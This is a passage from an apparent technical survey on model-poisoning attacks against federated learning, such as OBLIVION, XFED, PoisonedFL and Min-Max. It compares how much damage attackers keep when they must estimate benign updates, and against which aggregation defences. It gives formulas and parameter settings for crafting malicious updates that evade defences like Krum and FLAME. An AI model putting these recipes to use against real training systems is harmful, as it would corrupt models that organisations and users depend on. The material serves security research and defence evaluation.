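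The update direction changed for about 10% of parameters per round in nearly the first 1,000 rounds, and for more than 40% in roughly the last 1,500. Last round's direction is therefore right for about 90% of parameters early in training and for fewer than 60% later. If the values are Gaussian, the correlation between successive benign averages would fall from about 0.95 to at most 0.31. In Fang and colleagues' MNIST experiments, an attacker who used only its own clients' models got 72% to 76% of directions right. Although the settings differ, the figures suggest that past global models predict directions better than a fresh sample of clients' models early in training, but worse near convergence.

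### Forecasting and smoothing

Several untargeted attacks build their benign reference from past global models. *Denial-of-Service or Fine-Grained Control*, by Zhang, Yao and colleagues, describes an attack that uses a forecast of the next global model as this reference, so it needs no honest gradients for that step. Unlike simply reusing the last change, a forecast can follow a steady trend in which the steps between models get longer or shorter. However, it cannot predict the sampling noise in the next round.

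Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, in *OBLIVION*, keep a different record. Their attacker averages its own clients' honest updates in each round and blends the result with the blend from the round before:

$$\tilde b_t = \beta\, b_t + (1-\beta)\, \tilde b_{t-1}$$

Here $b_t$ is the current average and $\tilde b_t$ the smoothed one. The server selects 30 clients per round, about six of them compromised. The weight β on the current round is 0.7 when the server selects more than six compromised clients and 0.3 otherwise. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues explain this as a way to attack harder when more compromised clients take part, but it also makes statistical sense to give the current round more weight when it provides more gradients. If the true gradient did not change between rounds, a constant β of 0.7 would reduce the noise as much as averaging 1.9 rounds, and a constant β of 0.3 as much as averaging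 5.7 rounds. Smoothing cannot remove a bias that the compromised clients share in every round, because the past averages come from the same clients.

The attack adds smoothing to existing attacks such as Min-Max and also concentrates the perturbation on the most important parameters. On the Purchase data, smoothing alone lowered accuracy by a further 5.9 points on average over three attacks and four robust rules. The further drop ranged from 0.4 points for Min-Max against Multi-Krum to 22.1 points for "A Little Is Enough" against the same rule.

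It is hard to say how much of this comes from a better estimate. OBLIVION smooths the finished malicious update as well as the benign reference, so its uploads also become more alike from round to round. That could do more damage even if the estimate were no better. The result also depends on β. With both components on and β = 0.9, accuracy under the median was 28.5%, compared with 26.2% for Min-Max without OBLIVION, so adding OBLIVION made the attack weaker.

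Zhang, Zhou and colleagues also varied the share of compromised clients from 10% to 25%. The improvement over Min-Max first grew and then shrank. They attribute the decline to the current sample becoming good enough that history adds little. The error formulas also predict the decline, since history's advantage shrinks as *m* grows, but they don't predict the initial rise. Because this test used both components, smoothing may not explain either change.

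### Compromised clients that work alone

Working alone, each compromised client in *XFED* uses its own honest update φ as the centre and takes only the distance to move from history. In the stronger of the two versions, it moves directly backwards by a distance *q*, which gives the upload

$$\left(1 - \frac{q}{\|\varphi\|}\right)\varphi$$

The client only sends a weaker honest update if *q* is smaller than the length of φ, but the upload reverses every parameter if *q* is larger.

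To find *q*, the client lists every past change in the global model. For each parameter, it takes the median change and adds four times the median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance of the changes from their median. The length of the resulting vector is *q*. If a parameter has changed by 0.010, 0.011, 0.012, 0.015 and 0.040, the median is 0.012, the median absolute deviation is 0.002, and the entry is 0.020. Replacing the unusual change of 0.040 with 0.016 would not alter the entry. The factor of four is below 5.19, the threshold for an outlier in a standard test.

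Averaging removes noise, so a global step is usually shorter than a single client's update, but *q* may still be large enough to reverse some updates. The list covers the whole of training, and early steps tend to be longer than later ones, so *q* may stay large while honest updates shrink. The attack would then reverse more updates as training goes on.

The experiments compare this attack with Min-Max, in which the attacker pools the honest updates of all compromised clients. A fifth of the clients were malicious. The table shows attack impact on MNIST, in percentage points, under five defences. SignGuard filters updates by sign and length, FLAME clusters them by direction and clips long ones, and FoolsGold detects clients whose updates resemble each other.

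| Defence | XFED | Min-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 12.2 | 11.4 |
| Trimmed mean | 15.2 | 13.6 |
| SignGuard | 81.2 | 25.2 |
| FLAME | 79.2 | 34.1 |
| FoolsGold | 36.1 | 3.6 |

The clients do no worse here working alone, and under some defences they do much better. History is probably only part of the reason. Under Min-Max, every compromised client sends the same vector, which is the pattern FoolsGold is designed to detect, whereas XFED's clients send different vectors because their honest updates differ. The MNIST data was also independent and identically distributed across clients, so each client's honest update was representative of the others'.

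### Attacks without honest gradients

Some attackers have no honest gradients, for instance because they control fake clients that have no data. MPAF is an early attack of this kind. As Xie and colleagues describe it, the attacker picks a random model at the start, and in each round every fake client uploads a magnified difference between that model and the current global model. This pulls the global model towards one that classifies at random.

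MPAF needs no estimate of the benign updates, and this affects which defences it can get past. In Xie and colleagues' tests, it reduced models trained with plain averaging to random guessing on all the image datasets. On CIFAR-10, it did the same when the server's only defence was to limit the length of each update, and it raised the error under the trimmed mean from 34.7% to 67.7%. Under Multi-Krum, the error was 34.8% with or without the attack. MPAF's uploads are not designed to lie near the benign ones, so a filter based on distance rejects them.

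*Fabricated Flips* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) assumes encrypted channels and fake clients with no data, so the attacker uses the current global model to make synthetic images. One version adjusts the images until the global model assigns every class the same probability. The other trains a generator, a network that produces images, to make images that do not belong to a randomly chosen class, then labels them as that class. In both versions, the attacker trains a local model on the synthetic images and adds a penalty that keeps the local model's deviation from the global model similar to that of a benign client.

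Huang and colleagues report that the attack often more than halved accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, and did about as well as attacks with more knowledge. On CIFAR-10, its updates got past each defence they considered in at least half of the cases. So an attacker can produce updates that pass for benign without any real data. The attacker still needs the global model, which supplies the images and the starting point for training.

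FedPerturb does need honest gradients, though mainly as a disguise. Jin, Fu and colleagues, in *FedPerturb*, leave most of each compromised client's honest update unchanged and alter a small set of parameters near the model's output, less than 0.5% of them in ResNet18. The attacker averages its clients' honest values for those parameters, reverses the average and enlarges it until the whole update is longer by a chosen factor *S*. If the honest update has length 10, the altered part has length 1 and *S* is 1.5, the attacker can multiply that part by

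$$\sqrt{(1.5 \times 10)^2 - (10^2 - 1^2)} \approx 11.2$$

The multiplier can be larger when a model has normalisation layers, which keep running statistics of the data that pass through them. If clients also upload the changes in those statistics, the length of a ResNet18 update rises from about 20 to about 400. For an altered part of length 1 and *S* = 1.5, the multiplier then rises from about 22 to about 447.

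Jin and colleagues say that the attack does not noticeably change an update's direction, but their formula doesn't support this for *S* = 1.5. The cosine between the altered and the honest update is at most 1/*S*, or 0.67, so the angle between them is at least 48°. Even so, the attack got past five defences in their tests, and past three of them with only 2% of clients malicious. A per-parameter median should limit the attack better, since the size of an extreme value doesn't affect the median.

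### PoisonedFL

Xie and colleagues' PoisonedFL attack also uses fake clients without data, but it makes much more use of past global models than MPAF does. It relies on the observation that a model becomes useless if it moves far enough in almost any random direction. At the start, the attacker draws a random sign for each parameter. In every round, all its clients push each parameter in the direction of its sign, so the attacker never needs to know which way the benign clients are pushing the model.

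The attacker can use past global models to set the relative sizes of the entries in its next upload. It takes the last change in the global model and subtracts its own last upload, rescaled to the same length as that change. It then uses the absolute values of the difference, assuming that they resemble the sizes of benign entries. Suppose the global model last changed by (0.8, −0.6) and the attacker had uploaded (3, 4). Rescaled, the upload is (0.6, 0.8). The difference is (0.2, −1.4), so the entries of the next upload have sizes in the ratio 1 to 7. This only roughly removes the attacker's own contribution, because an exact subtraction would require knowing the aggregation rule. The method also gives larger entries to parameters that moved against the attack.

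The length of the upload is a factor *f* times the length of the last global change. The factor starts at 8, and the attacker multiplies it by 0.7 whenever the attack seems to have failed over the past 50 rounds, down to a minimum of 0.5. The attacker judges this by counting how many parameters moved in the direction of their random sign. If the server had rejected all its uploads, about half would match by chance, so the attacker keeps *f* only if a count that high would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. For a model with a million parameters, 50.12% matching is enough. Passing the test therefore shows that some of the attack is getting through, but not that it does much damage.

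The starting factor is high enough that the first uploads would exceed Krum's limit, which an earlier calculation put at 1.28√*V* when a fifth of clients are compromised. With about 120 benign clients per round, as in these experiments, and ρ = 0.1, an undisturbed global step would be about 0.33√*V* long, and the first uploads about 2.6√*V*. Three reductions of the factor would bring the upload below the limit, to 0.9√*V*.

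### Do attacks cancel themselves out?

Xie and colleagues attribute PoisonedFL's advantage to its consistency. Other attacks choose their direction again each round, so one round's push can undo the previous one. In the paper's MNIST test, MPAF's signs changed for more than 35% of parameters in every round. Under Fang and colleagues' attack, the error rate was high while the signs were mostly stable, and it fell as the signs began to change more often.

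A simple calculation gives the size of this effect. If a parameter gets a push of fixed size in each of *T* rounds, and the push reverses with probability *p* each time, its typical displacement, measured in pushes, is about

$$\sqrt{T\,\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

After 1,000 rounds, the displacement is 39 pushes with *p* = 0.4, 95 with *p* = 0.1, and 1,000 without reversals. In real training, the benign clients' updates counteract the pushes, so the displacement would not grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

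The argument has two weaknesses, however. Fang and colleagues' attack reverses its push because the benign direction has reversed, so it still opposes the benign clients in each round, which can slow training even if the pushes cancel out. Benign directions also become erratic as a model nears convergence, so the changing signs may result from the attack's failure rather than cause it.

Consistency is not enough either. "A Little Is Enough" adds the same kind of shift in every round, but in Xie and colleagues' MNIST tests it raised the error by less than one point under Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean, and did not raise it under the median, probably because the shift was too small. PoisonedFL combines a fixed direction with a scale that starts high and falls only when the uploads seem to have no effect. Both parts seem to matter. Xie and colleagues report that the attack works less well with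 a fixed large scale or with entries of equal size.

### Does it beat attacks that see the benign updates?

Xie and colleagues compared PoisonedFL with five attacks that had access to every genuine client's update. They simulated 1,200 genuine clients and 240 fake ones, with a tenth of all clients taking part in each round. Across five datasets and eight defences, PoisonedFL caused the highest error in 32 of 40 cases. In six of the remaining cases, PoisonedFL and at least one of the other attacks both reduced the model to random guessing or worse.

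The table gives attack impact on MNIST in percentage points. The last column is from *XFED*, which retested PoisonedFL in a different setting. FLTrust is a defence that compares clients' updates with one the server computes on a small trusted dataset.

| Defence | Best attack that sees all updates | MPAF | PoisonedFL | PoisonedFL in *XFED* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 4.7 | 0.7 | 73.2 | 4.7 |
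| Median | 3.8 | 4.0 | 81.8 | 8.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 4.7 | 9.1 | 86.6 | 14.0 |
| FLTrust | 9.1 | 0.0 | 85.2 | 7.2 |
| FLAME | 1.4 | −0.1 | 85.7 | 3.6 |

In Xie and colleagues' tests, an attacker with no data and no view of the benign updates did far more damage than attackers who saw them all. In *XFED*'s retest, most of that damage disappeared. *XFED* used a smaller, cross-silo system with independent and identically distributed data on MNIST, whereas Xie and colleagues used heterogeneous data, which let a malicious update differ more from the others without standing out.

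The length of training may matter more. PoisonedFL relies on many small changes accumulating, and Xie and colleagues trained on MNIST for more than 2,000 rounds. Some of *XFED*'s runs on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 lasted only about 250 rounds. If the attacker waits for a new window of 50 rounds after each reduction, lowering *f* from 8 to 0.5 takes 400 rounds, so a short run could end before the uploads are small enough to get past the defense. An attacker in a long-running system would have enough time, provided it took part often enough to see the broadcasts.

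Knowing the benign updates may still help an attacker, despite PoisonedFL's success. The attacks it beat on MNIST did little damage even with that knowledge, so they may use it badly. On Purchase with the trimmed mean, Fang and colleagues' attack, which saw every benign update, had an impact of 61.7 points, compared with 45.5 for PoisonedFL. A fairer test would give PoisonedFL the actual sizes of the entries in the benign updates, instead of those it infers from the last change in the global model, and measure how much more damage it does.

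## How much damage is lost when benign updates are estimated?

An attacker who estimates the benign updates should do less damage than one who runs the same attack and sees them all. Researchers measure the difference by running both versions in the same setting and comparing their attack impacts, the percentage points of accuracy that each removes. The retained share is the impact with partial knowledge divided by the impact with full knowledge. If the full-knowledge attack cuts accuracy from 90% to 50% and the partial-knowledge attack cuts it from 90% to 60%, the impacts are 40 and 30 points and the retained share is 75%.

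### Fifteen pairs from one paper

Fang and colleagues ran both versions on five classification tasks with 100 clients, 20 of them compromised. They used heterogeneous data and averaged the results of 50 runs. CH-MNIST, one of the datasets, consists of tissue images from patients with colorectal cancer. The table gives the error rates and the retained shares calculated from them.

| Task | Rule | No attack | Partial knowledge | Full knowledge | Retained share |
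|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | Krum | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 88% |
| | Trimmed mean | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 28% |
| | Median | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 38% |
| MNIST, neural network | Krum | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 97% |
| | Trimmed mean | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 47% |
| | Median | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 85% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Krum | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 99% |
| | Trimmed mean | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 89% |
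| | Median | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 60% |
| CH-MNIST | Krum | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 85% |
| | Trimmed mean | 0.17 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 100% |
| | Median | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 87% |
| Breast cancer | Krum | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 100% |
| | Trimmed mean | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 92% |
| | Median | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 93% |

The low shares under the trimmed mean probably come from wrong guesses about which way each parameter would have moved. For the neural network on MNIST, the attacker guessed 76% of these directions correctly. If all parameters mattered equally, the 24% of wrong guesses would cancel an equal number of correct ones and leave 52% of the full push, which is close to the measured retained share of 47%. The match may be partly luck, since damage need not grow in proportion to the push, and the same attack retained 85% against the median.

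The two versions are also constructed differently, so estimation error does not explain the whole gap. The difference in construction should matter little against the trimmed mean and median, since both versions aim for values beyond the benign range. It could matter more against Krum, where the partial-knowledge attacker tests its attack on its own 20 honest models instead of the 80 benign ones the server will receive.

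Even so, the attack on Krum does almost as much damage with estimated updates. It starts from the broadcast global model, which the attacker knows exactly. Once Krum selects the crafted model, the server discards that round's honest training, even if many of the guessed directions are wrong. Some of these results are also close to the worst possible. On Fashion-MNIST, both versions of the attack reach the error of random guessing, about 0.90, so the ratio can't show which one is stronger. This limit doesn't explain the tie on CH-MNIST under the trimmed mean, where the error of 0.69 is well below that of random guessing among eight classes. That task may be easy to damage, since even crude label flipping, where compromised clients train on wrong labels, raised the error there to 0.37.

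Rounding makes some of the shares imprecise. The 38% for logistic regression under the median could be anywhere from 31% to 44%. Repeating an experiment also changes the figures slightly. Fang and colleagues report 0.23 in one place and 0.25 in another for the partial-knowledge attack on logistic regression under the trimmed mean.

The choice of which model the server keeps makes a larger difference. The table describes the last global model. When the server instead kept the model with the lowest test error during training, the partial-knowledge attack on the neural network under the median raised the error only to 0.11, while the full-knowledge attack still raised it to 0.32. The retained share fell from 85% to 19%. The attacker working from estimates seems to have let the model reach a low error at some point before degrading it, while the attacker who saw everything did not.

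Fang and colleagues also ran a version of the logistic regression experiment on 6,000 MNIST images split randomly among the clients. The retained share was 75% under both the trimmed mean and the median, compared with 28% and 38% on the heterogeneous data. Most of this difference comes from the full-knowledge attack. Under the median, the partial-knowledge attack reached an error of 0.19 on both kinds of data, but the full-knowledge attack reached 0.21 on the random split and 0.29 on the heterogeneous data. Heterogeneity seems to make more damage possible, but an attacker who sees only its own clients can't achieve all of it. The random split also had a tenth as much data, so heterogeneity may not explain the whole difference.

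### The same attack against seven rules

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr provide a cleaner comparison because the two versions of their attack tailored to the server's rule differ only in the gradients they use. They compromised 20% of clients and tested seven rules: Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan, trimmed mean, median, adaptive federated averaging, and a defence by Fang and colleagues that discards the updates that most worsen the model on validation data. The table shows their published impacts averaged over the rules.

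| Setting | Full knowledge | Partial knowledge | Retained share | Without the seventh rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 45.1 | 42.8 | 95% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 44.8 | 38.5 | 86% | 82% |
| Purchase | 34.1 | 33.7 | 99% | 98% |
| MNIST | 23.2 | 21.2 | 92% | 83% |
| FEMNIST | 52.1 | 42.4 | 82% | 76% |
| AlexNet, 10 of 50 clients per round | 30.7 | 25.0 | 82% | 75% |
| VGG11, 10 of 50 clients per round | 22.0 | 18.8 | 85% | 79% |

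The last column leaves out the validation-based defence because the attacker can beat it without estimating anything. Every compromised client sends an arbitrarily large vector. The defence scores each update by computing a trimmed mean with and without that update, but the trimmed mean removes the huge vectors in both cases, so malicious and benign updates get almost the same score and some malicious ones survive. On MNIST, this attack takes away 84.2 points whether or not the attacker can see the benign updates. Including this defence would make estimates look more effective against the other six rules than they are.

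Estimating benign updates instead of seeing them reduces an attack's damage only slightly on CIFAR-10 with AlexNet, where the data are independent and identically distributed and the attacker has ten clients' gradients. The reduction is larger on FEMNIST, where clients' data differ more and the server picks 60 of 3,400 clients per round, so the attacker's own clients are less representative of the rest.

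Partial participation hurts both attackers, because in some rounds the server selects few or no compromised clients. It also makes estimation harder. With 10 of 50 clients selected and 10 compromised, about 8% of rounds contain no compromised client and 27% contain exactly one. If the attacker estimates only from the selected compromised clients, it cannot estimate the spread of updates in about a third of rounds.

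### Why Krum depends on exact knowledge

The share of the attack's impact that is retained also varies by aggregation rule. Pooled over the five settings where the same tests were run with both full and partial knowledge, without the 10-of-50 sampling, the partial-knowledge attack retained 75% of its full-knowledge impact against Krum, 84% against Multi-Krum, 88% against Bulyan and the median, 90% against adaptive federated averaging and 95% against the trimmed mean.

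Seeing the benign gradients helps an attacker more against Krum than against the other rules, and Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attribute this to Krum adopting a single update. An attacker who sees the gradients can tune its own update to be as harmful as possible while Krum still selects it, and no other update dilutes the harm. The other rules combine several updates, many of them benign. An attacker cannot remove the influence of those benign updates whether or not it sees them, so exact knowledge adds less.

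Krum also selects a single update, so if the attacker overestimates the limit slightly, Krum picks a benign one and the attack does no damage in that round. A similar mistake against the trimmed mean changes the damage only a little. Krum's sensitivity to this error matters most when the benign clients differ in ways the attacker can't see. On FEMNIST, the attack's impact under Krum falls from 30.0 points to 2.9 when the attacker has to estimate the benign updates, which is 10% of the original impact.

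The average of 75% probably understates how much Krum's vulnerability depends on the attacker knowing the benign updates. The attack retained 99% of its damage on Purchase and on CIFAR-10 with AlexNet, but there both versions of the attack left the model at or near random guessing. Where the two versions had room to differ, the attack retained 66% on CIFAR-10 with VGG11 and 71% on MNIST. When only 10 of 50 clients took part in each round, it retained 46% and 48% for the two CIFAR-10 models.

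This is nearly the reverse of what Fang and colleagues found, since their attack retained 85% to 100% of its damage against Krum and often much less against the trimmed mean. The attacks' starting points may explain the difference. Fang and colleagues start from the broadcast global model, while Shejwalkar and Houmansadr start from the estimated benign mean, even when they reimplement Fang and colleagues' attack. The reimplemented attack's impact on Krum drops from 18.3 to 1.9 points on FEMNIST. Krum may therefore be sensitive to estimation error mainly when the attack depends on the estimate to place its update.

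### How reliable are the differences?

In some of Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's tests, the attacker did better with estimates than with the real updates. On Purchase under the trimmed mean, Min-Max, which doesn't use the server's rule, had an impact of 16.9 points with full knowledge and 26.8 with partial knowledge. Against Krum on CIFAR-10 with AlexNet, the impact of the attack from *A Little Is Enough* rose from 9.9 to 18.1 points. Knowing less is unlikely to have helped the attacker. The gaps may instead reflect variation between training runs, because each figure averages three runs, and the full- and partial-knowledge attacks were tested in separate runs with different starting weights and data splits.

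In some pairs, partial knowledge gave an impact eight to ten points higher than full knowledge did, which is a reason to distrust any single pair. The overall pattern is more convincing, since partial knowledge gave a lower impact in 43 of the 49 pairs for the tailored attack, the same impact in four and a higher impact in two.

The paper's text and its main results table also disagree in places. They compare an attacker who has both the benign updates and the rule with one who has neither:

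| Setting | Impacts in the text | Impacts in the table |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Krum | 39.2 → 27.0 | 33.9 → 25.3 |
| MNIST, Multi-Krum | 14.9 → 14.4 | 18.6 → 15.0 |
| FEMNIST, Krum | 30.0 → 1.9 | 30.0 → 8.0 |
| FEMNIST, Multi-Krum | 78.8 → 55.3 | 78.8 → 79.5 |

For FEMNIST under Multi-Krum, the attacker who knows less either loses 23.5 points or gains 0.7, depending on which figures are right. These comparisons also change the attack, because an attacker who doesn't know the aggregation rule has to use a generic attack. The retained shares above don't have this problem, because they compare the tailored attack only with itself.

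The generic attacks lost less on FEMNIST than the tailored one. Min-Max averaged 44.6 points over the seven rules with full knowledge and 42.3 with partial knowledge. Knowing the rule therefore added 7.5 points for an attacker who saw the benign updates and almost nothing for one who didn't. But on CIFAR-10 with AlexNet, it added about 11 or 12 points whether or not the attacker saw them, so a tailored attack can still do more damage than a generic one when the attacker's estimate is good.

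The same table compares full and partial knowledge for the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, which did not include that comparison. Averaged over the seven rules, the attack's impact on CIFAR-10 with AlexNet was 17.2 points with full knowledge and 17.0 with partial knowledge. On FEMNIST, it fell from 12.7 to 8.2. The claim that compromised clients' own data suffice thus holds fairly well when clients have interchangeable data, but the attack loses about a third of its impact when they don't.

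### Clipping instead of rejection

Newer defences differ in how they depend on the benign updates. *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) attacks centered clipping, in which the server shortens any update longer than a fixed limit and averages the results. The attacker uses an honest gradient as a reference and pushes every parameter against the reference's sign until the update reaches the length limit.

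With 20% of clients compromised, the attack reduced Fashion-MNIST accuracy from 84% to 40% when the attacker knew the benign gradients and to 47% when the attacker did not, so it did 84% as much damage without that knowledge. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 66% to 11% with the gradients known and to 10% with them unknown, both about the level of random guessing.

The difference is small partly because the server sets the limit in advance, so the attacker doesn't need the benign updates to find it. Exceeding the limit also does little to weaken the attack, because the server shortens the update instead of rejecting it. The full-knowledge version makes little use of the extra information. Its reference can be one randomly chosen benign gradient, which estimates the average no better than one of the attacker's own gradients when the data are identically distributed.

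Yang and colleagues also tested backdoor attacks, where knowing the benign updates helped more when the server selected a subset of clients. In one defence, clients send running averages of their gradients, and the server averages the *n* − *m* of them that lie closest together. On FEMNIST with 10% of clients compromised, the backdoor worked on 83% of inputs when the attacker knew the benign gradients and 44% when it did not. An existing attack without the new optimisation reached 43%, so the optimisation added almost nothing when the benign gradients were unknown. With 30% of clients compromised, the backdoor worked on 96% of inputs when the attacker knew the gradients and 87% when it did not.

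*Covert Model Poisoning Against Federated Learning* gives a formula for how far partial knowledge makes a targeted attack on plain averaging miss its target, but the formula can't be right as printed. If all clients hold the same model, the attacker's estimate is exact and the attack should hit its target. Yet when a fifth of equally weighted clients are compromised, the formula gives a squared error of 3.24 times the squared length of that model.

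### When clients add noise to protect their privacy

Under local differential privacy, each client randomises its update before uploading it, so that the upload reveals little about any one training example. In *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy*, Wang, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested attackers with three levels of knowledge in such systems, using labels that differ from the usual ones. An attacker with global knowledge intercepts the benign clients' randomised uploads, one with partial knowledge knows only the number of benign clients, and one with local knowledge knows neither the uploads nor that number.

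Each level comes with a different attack. With local knowledge, compromised clients train their models to increase the loss. With partial knowledge, the attacker also trains one model honestly on its own data, as an estimate $\theta_{est}$ of what the benign clients will send, and trains a harmful target model $\theta_{target}$. It then uploads

$$\frac{n\,\theta_{target} - (n-m)\,\theta_{est}}{m}$$

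which makes the mean equal the target if the estimate is right. With 2 of 20 clients compromised, this is ten times the target minus nine times the estimate.

When the server used no robust rule, this second attack raised the error on Fashion-MNIST from 22% to 90%, compared with 56% for the first. All clients in this test, including the compromised ones, added noise to their gradients by the same procedure. The larger increase may owe more to the tenfold scaling than to the estimate. An error of 90% is equivalent to random guessing, so seeing the benign updates could not have made the attack more damaging.

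The result was different under robust rules. With 3 of 20 clients compromised and the server using Multi-Krum, the better of the two attacks raised the error only from 22.4% to 30.6%. Wang and colleagues report errors above 60% for the same protocol and share of compromised clients when the attacker intercepted the benign uploads and kept its own update close to their centre. On these figures, the attacker without interception did at most roughly a fifth of the damage. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of interception, because the attack with interception is also better designed against the filter.

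The benefit of interception was less clear under the trimmed mean. In a second protocol, where each client also passes its data through a private preprocessing layer, an attacker who could not see the benign uploads caused an error of 55.6% on Fashion-MNIST by skipping the noise step. With interception and the same number of compromised clients, the error also exceeded 50%.

Wang and colleagues found that heterogeneous data made Multi-Krum more vulnerable but could help the trimmed mean. In the noisy-gradient protocol on MNIST, with strongly heterogeneous data, three compromised clients reduced accuracy by only about 10%. The researchers suggest that compromised clients with unbalanced data produce uneven updates, which the trimmed mean is more likely to remove. Strong privacy noise instead helped the attack, and compromising 5% to 10% of clients was enough to make it highly effective, even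 under robust rules.

### What happens with fewer compromised clients?

Each additional compromised client gives the attacker another upload and another honest gradient to estimate from. Most experiments vary the number of compromised clients under partial knowledge only, which mixes the two effects. Yang and colleagues varied it under both partial and full knowledge. The table shows attack impacts on FEMNIST, where the server averaged random groups of updates before clipping them.

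| Compromised share | Fang's attack, full knowledge | Fang's attack, partial knowledge | Yang's attack, full knowledge | Yang's attack, partial knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3 | 2 | 9 | 5 |
| 5% | 12 | 4 | 82 | 83 |
| 10% | 27 | 12 | 83 | 80 |
| 20% | 60 | 40 | 83 | 79 |

Fang and colleagues' attack retains 33% of its damage when the attacker controls 5% of clients and 67% when it controls 20%, as expected if more clients give a better estimate. The 2% row is weak evidence because a one-point difference is within the noise. Yang and colleagues' attack is so strong at 5% and above that the share of damage it retains doesn't measure the quality of the estimate.

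Fang and colleagues' partial-knowledge attack became more effective as the total number of clients grew, even though the compromised share stayed at 20%. They attribute this to the attacker guessing the direction of each parameter more accurately.

The number of clients an attacker needs depends heavily on the aggregation rule. Fang and colleagues found that their attacks on MNIST became effective when the attacker controlled more than 10% to 15% of clients, and Wang and colleagues saw attack effectiveness rise sharply in the same range for a small image model under Multi-Krum. Against Krum, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's partial-knowledge attack reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to random guessing with two or three of 50 clients (5%). An attacker can evidently do great damage with a very rough estimate if the rule lets one malicious update replace all the others.

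Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues later argued in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2022) that shares such as 20% are unrealistic for production systems. In a system of a million phones, the attacker would have to control 200,000 of them, and some systems are far larger. The paper concluded that when the attacker controls a realistic share, production systems are highly robust to untargeted poisoning, even with simple defences.

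An attacker could control a high share of clients more easily by registering fake ones, as in PoisonedFL, than by breaking into real ones, but only if the service allows that many registrations. Others have looked for attacks that work with few clients, such as FedPerturb. Yang and colleagues report that a single compromised client among 50 reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy under centered clipping to 12% without seeing any benign gradients. This result needs confirmation, because the same attack with a larger share of clients, 5%, left accuracy at 47%.

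Percentages from small simulations also don't carry over directly to phones. If an attacker controls one client in 50 and the server uses all 50, that client takes part in every round. If an attacker controls 0.1% of a million phones and the server samples 100, at least one compromised phone takes part in only about 10% of rounds. The attacker could still get a good estimate by pooling gradients from its unselected phones, but it would have too few uploads to make much use of it.

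In a small group of organisations, an attacker could plausibly control 20% of the clients, since that takes only one compromised hospital among five. However, the attacker would then have to estimate the other four hospitals' updates from a single hospital's data.

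## Does a poor estimate make the attack easier to detect?

A poor estimate can push a malicious update outside the range the server accepts, but it can also make the attacker too cautious, which makes the update harder to tell from an honest one. If the attacker misplaces the centre of the benign updates, its own update is further from them even before it adds any perturbation. If it overestimates their spread, it perturbs its update too much, and if it underestimates the spread, it does less damage than it could have. The safety margin in *A Little Is Enough* has to allow for all of these errors.

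### How far Min-Max overshoots

Min-Max keeps the malicious update no farther from any of the attacker's own honest gradients than the largest distance between any two of them. But the server never receives those gradients, because the compromised clients upload the malicious update instead. Detection depends on the update's distance from the other clients' gradients, which the attacker's reference fits less well.

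Take a large model whose clients have independent, equally noisy gradients, and suppose the direction of the perturbation is unrelated to the sampling error in the attacker's average. Any two honest gradients are then about √(2*V*) apart. Each of the attacker's own gradients is at a squared distance of only *V*(1 − 1/*m*) from their average, because it is part of that average. A perturbation of length γ adds γ² to this, and Min-Max allows a total of 2*V*:

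$$V\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right) + \gamma^2 = 2V \quad\Rightarrow\quad \gamma^2 = V\left(1+\frac{1}{m}\right)$$

A benign gradient that the attacker has not seen is at a squared distance of *V*(1 + 1/*m*) from the attacker's average. Adding γ² gives 2*V*(1 + 1/*m*), so the malicious update is

$$\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{m}}$$

times as far from the benign updates as they are from each other. Half of the excess in squared distance comes from the misplaced centre. The other half comes from γ, which is too large because the attacker's own gradients lie unusually close to their own average.

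Whether the server rejects the update depends on how much slack its filter leaves. Under Krum, a malicious update has *m* − 1 copies at distance zero and needs *n* − 2*m* − 1 benign neighbours, while a benign update needs *n* − *m* − 2. Krum therefore selects the malicious one if

$$(n-2m-1)\left(1+\frac{1}{m}\right) < n-m-2$$

which simplifies to *n* < *m*² + *m* + 1.

| Compromised clients | γ, in √*V* | Excess distance to benign updates | Largest *n* at which Krum selects the update |
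|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.22 | 22% | none (Krum needs at least 7 clients) |
| 5 | 1.10 | 10% | 30 |
| 10 | 1.05 | 5% | 110 |
| 20 | 1.02 | 2% | 420 |

If a fifth of the clients are compromised, an attacker who has to estimate the other clients' updates needs at least four compromised clients to get past Krum. For an attacker who can see those updates, there is no estimation error, and two are enough.

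Under these assumptions, Min-Sum as published doesn't overshoot. It allows γ² = *V*(1 − 1/*m*), which exactly offsets the error in the estimated centre, so the malicious update is √(2*V*) from the unseen benign updates no matter how few clients the attacker has.

The result for Min-Max changes if the perturbation depends on the sampling error. The inverse unit vector points against the attacker's whole average, sampling error included. The attacker's own gradients contain that error and the unseen ones don't, so the perturbation moves the update further from the former than from the latter. The squared distance to an unseen gradient becomes

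$$2V\left(1+\frac{1-t}{m}\right), \qquad t = \frac{\gamma}{\lVert \bar g_m \rVert}$$

When the attack is strong enough to reverse the average, *t* is greater than 1 and the overshoot becomes an undershoot. With ten compromised clients and a true gradient whose squared length is 0.1*V*, *t* is 2.3, and the malicious update is 7% closer to the benign updates than the benign updates are to each other. The inverse sign also depends on the average, so it should behave similarly. The 5% excess fits the inverse standard deviation better because, when gradients are Gaussian, errors in the standard deviation are independent of errors in the mean.

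### When the attacker holds back

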